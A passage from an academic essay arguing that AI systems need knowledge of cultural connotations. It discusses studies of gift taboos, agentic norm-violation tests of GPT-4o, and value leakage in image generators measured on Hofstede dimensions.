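Researchers have often measured "cultural alignment" in a third way, by giving models questions from values surveys and comparing the answers with national results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind this method and found all of them unreliable: that the result reflects the model and not the design of the test, that a match with a culture on some issues predicts a match on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the real values. A model could therefore look well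 aligned with a country just because people there give middling answers.

Even a reliable survey of values would not reveal what went wrong in Taipei, because Kramer and Ko could have given identical answers about the importance of honouring a guest.

### Correct outputs that convey something else

If the third premise is true, a system can carry out a task correctly and still convey the wrong thing. Qiu and colleagues tested this with requests set in 17 countries, some of which broke a local norm. In one, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. A model passes if its reply acknowledges the problem. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4o passed on 18% of the shopping requests and 57% of the requests about discussion forums. When it worked as an agent on a website, both figures fell to about 8%.

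Newer models may do better, but the drop shows that the premise needs a small change. It should concern what a system takes into account when it acts, because a model that represents connotations can still fail. The friend in China gets the clock whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or doesn't use it. GPT-4o had some knowledge of these connotations, since it raised more than half of the forum problems in chat. It failed to use that knowledge when it had a website to operate, much as other models went along with hidden taboos that they could identify when asked.

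*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines image-generation prompts that leave room for different values, such as "a teacher and students communicating in a classroom". A picture of pupils waiting with raised hands and one of a teacher leaning in to listen to a pupil both fit that prompt, but they suggest different attitudes to authority. If a generator regularly favours one attitude, it adds a message that nobody requested. Lyu and colleagues call this *visual value leakage*.

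They used 960 scenarios, 160 for each of six dimensions on which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared countries. These include power distance (how far people accept unequal authority) and individualism. Six image generators drew the scenarios from English and Chinese prompts, which either named no country or set the scene in the United States or China. Three AI models then looked for visible evidence of each side of the dimension. A picture counted as supporting a side if at least two of the three models found such evidence. The score for each dimension is

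S = (n_A − n_B) / (n_A + n_B + n_both)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of pictures that support only one side or only the other, and n_both is the number that support both. As an invented example, suppose 10 pictures show only acceptance of unequal power, 80 show only equality, and 10 show both. The score for power distance is then (10 − 80)/100, or −0.7.

The real scores for power distance were between −0.60 and −0.79, so all six generators strongly favoured equality. All six also favoured enjoyment over restraint, with scores from 0.53 to 0.80. The preference for individualism was much weaker, with scores from −0.02 to 0.34. Switching the prompts from English to Chinese changed no dimension's score by more than 0.09 on average. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States had a larger effect. With English prompts, it raised the power-distance score by 0.31 on average, a net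 shift of 31 pictures in every 100, although the pictures generally still leaned towards equality.

This is good evidence that a picture can match its prompt and still convey extra meaning, and that writing the prompt in another language does little to change that meaning. It is much weaker evidence that the extra meaning insults or misleads anyone. The AI judges applied one set of criteria to every picture, so a teacher leaning towards a pupil counted as a sign of equality wherever the viewer lived. A viewer in Chengdu might instead see a conscientious teacher whose authority nobody doubts. The study varied the picture and the setting but not the audience, so it can't show that the same picture has different connotations in different societies. Nine people from several cultural backgrounds checked 60 of the pictures and agreed fairly well with the main automatic method (0.65, where 0 is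 chance and 1 is perfect), but they used versions of the same criteria.

Hofstede-style country scores also can't show what a suitable picture would look like. They put China at 80 and the United States at 40 for power distance, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those numbers don't establish what S a typical Chinese classroom would get, so a negative S for pictures set in China isn't in itself a mistake. The country scores can show the direction of a difference, and the generators got that direction right, drawing more deference in China than in the United States.

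The generators also don't seem limited to one set of values. When the researchers added a visible detail that expressed one side of power distance, their judges found that side in 79% of the pictures, compared with 33% without the detail. The generators can depict both attitudes to authority but tend to depict one of them when the prompt doesn't specify which. This supports the claim that correct reference doesn't settle what an output conveys, but it doesn't show that the systems fail because they track only reference.

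### Asking, looking it up and playing safe

Even if the premises are true, a system might avoid giving offence without representing connotations. It could look up customs, ask the user, or keep to forms that offend nobody.

Looking up gift taboos would have helped Kramer. In *The perils of 'taboo' gifts*, Stokel-Walker quotes advice from the etiquette guide Debrett's to do some research first. The etiquette expert William Hanson adds that the two sides agree on most diplomatic gifts in advance. An AI system with a search tool can find a list of taboo gifts in seconds, so it doesn't need to memorise one.

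However, a system that searches for a connotation still has to apply what it finds. A list that includes "clocks" doesn't settle whether a watch counts. Hershcovich and colleagues make a similar point about allusions. A search can locate the "new Jerusalem" in the Book of Revelation, but the model has to work out what it contributes to Blixen's story, and a citation can make a weak interpretation look well documented. If the system understands what it has found, its hidden states may carry the connotation while it works on the request. That could meet all four conditions for representing a connotation, including use. The argument's conclusion doesn't require the knowledge to be permanent.

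Asking the user doesn't help when the user is the one who doesn't know. Kramer would have said that a watch was a fine present. The system also has to decide when a question is worth the trouble. Let p be the probability that an act will offend, L the harm if it does, and q the nuisance of asking. If asking would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × L > q

A system needs at least a rough estimate of which acts have risky connotations to ask about them selectively. Without one, it can only ask about every act or none.

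The study that MBZUAI describes offers some evidence that models with more cultural knowledge also ask better questions. Six models recommended recipes in 1,200 conversations with simulated users, whom the researchers based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well at reproducing patterns of similarity between countries, also asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. With so few models, the link could be a coincidence. The volunteers who read a sample of the conversations also found the recipes repetitive.

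Acting cautiously requires knowing which actions are safe in a given culture. In Mandarin, the word for "book", *shū*, sounds the same as a word for "lose", and some people avoid giving books for that reason, though Hanson recommends them as a present that won't offend a colleague anywhere in the world. Doing nothing can carry a connotation too. Leibo and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Peter Railton in which Martha imagines being stranded overnight in Tokyo, where her old friend Kisho lives. If she calls, he may feel obliged to entertain her, but if she doesn't, he may take it as a slight. Cautious defaults still reduce the number of mistakes, even in a system that doesn't know every connotation.

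Leibo and colleagues dislike neutral defaults for another reason. They argue that a system designed to suit every audience ends up sounding like a corporate customer-service representative and pleases nobody. They prefer many systems that communities can customise. They also reject alignment as a goal, because they think the term implies people share some hidden objective. In their view, societies hold together despite deep disagreements because they have ways of managing conflict.

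If every community had its own system, perhaps no system would need to know other communities' connotations. This seems workable for their example of a comedy-writing app and a technical-support app, because users choose the context when they choose the app. But it would not have helped Kramer, because an assistant customised for British officials would have approved the watch. People most need advice about connotations when they deal with somebody outside their own community. Even if we accept the objection to the word "alignment" and aim instead to help people live together despite their differences, a system still needs to know other communities' connotations to avoid needless insults.

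### Knowledge without respect

The argument says that knowledge of connotation is necessary for alignment, not that it is sufficient. A system that knows a connotation may not respect it. Someone who wanted to insult Ko could have used the pun to do so. Eight is lucky in China because it sounds like a word for wealth, and a dishonest seller could use that to make a bad flat more attractive.

Keeping a system ignorant would also be a poor defence. Suppose a user asks for help sending a large clock to a rival in Taipei on his eightieth birthday. The user already knows the pun, and only a system that knows it too can recognise the insult and refuse. Manipulation is a more serious worry, because a system could use the same knowledge that helps it avoid offence to influence users through connotations they don't notice. The safeguards have to come from the system's values and from people who monitor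 it.

Adapting to a person's presumed culture can also lead to stereotyping. When Lyu and colleagues set a scene between a guest and a host in China, one generator drew the guest bowing slightly and offering something with both hands to an older man in a Zhongshan suit, the high-collared jacket associated with Mao. Few hosts in China dress like that today. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' workshops made the same complaint about pictures that looked like "Pakistan from the 70s". A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, pointed out that adding women in hijabs to make pictures more diverse only showed more of the majority there. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

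Predicting how Ko might react to a gift is less risky than deciding what kind of person he is. If the prediction is wrong, Kramer gives him a model London bus instead of a watch, and no harm is done. A picture of him in a Zhongshan suit, by contrast, presents a guess about his culture as a fact about him. Even a prediction can be patronising, since a surgeon like Ko might resent the suggestion that he fears clocks. An assistant can reduce that risk by telling the giver privately that some people would mind such a gift.

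A system should also sometimes break a local convention it understands. Leibo and colleagues stress that "appropriate" doesn't mean "morally good", and point out that many people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research finding that women get more requests than men to do unrewarding tasks at work, and agree to them more often. An assistant that followed this convention when choosing somebody to take the minutes would usually choose a woman, and few people might object.

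The argument requires an assistant to know what its acts will mean to people, but not to always do what they expect. Knowing the connotations would help the assistant predict how an unexpected choice would come across and explain it tactfully. But the assistant can't use connotations to decide whether to make that choice, because that is a question about fairness.
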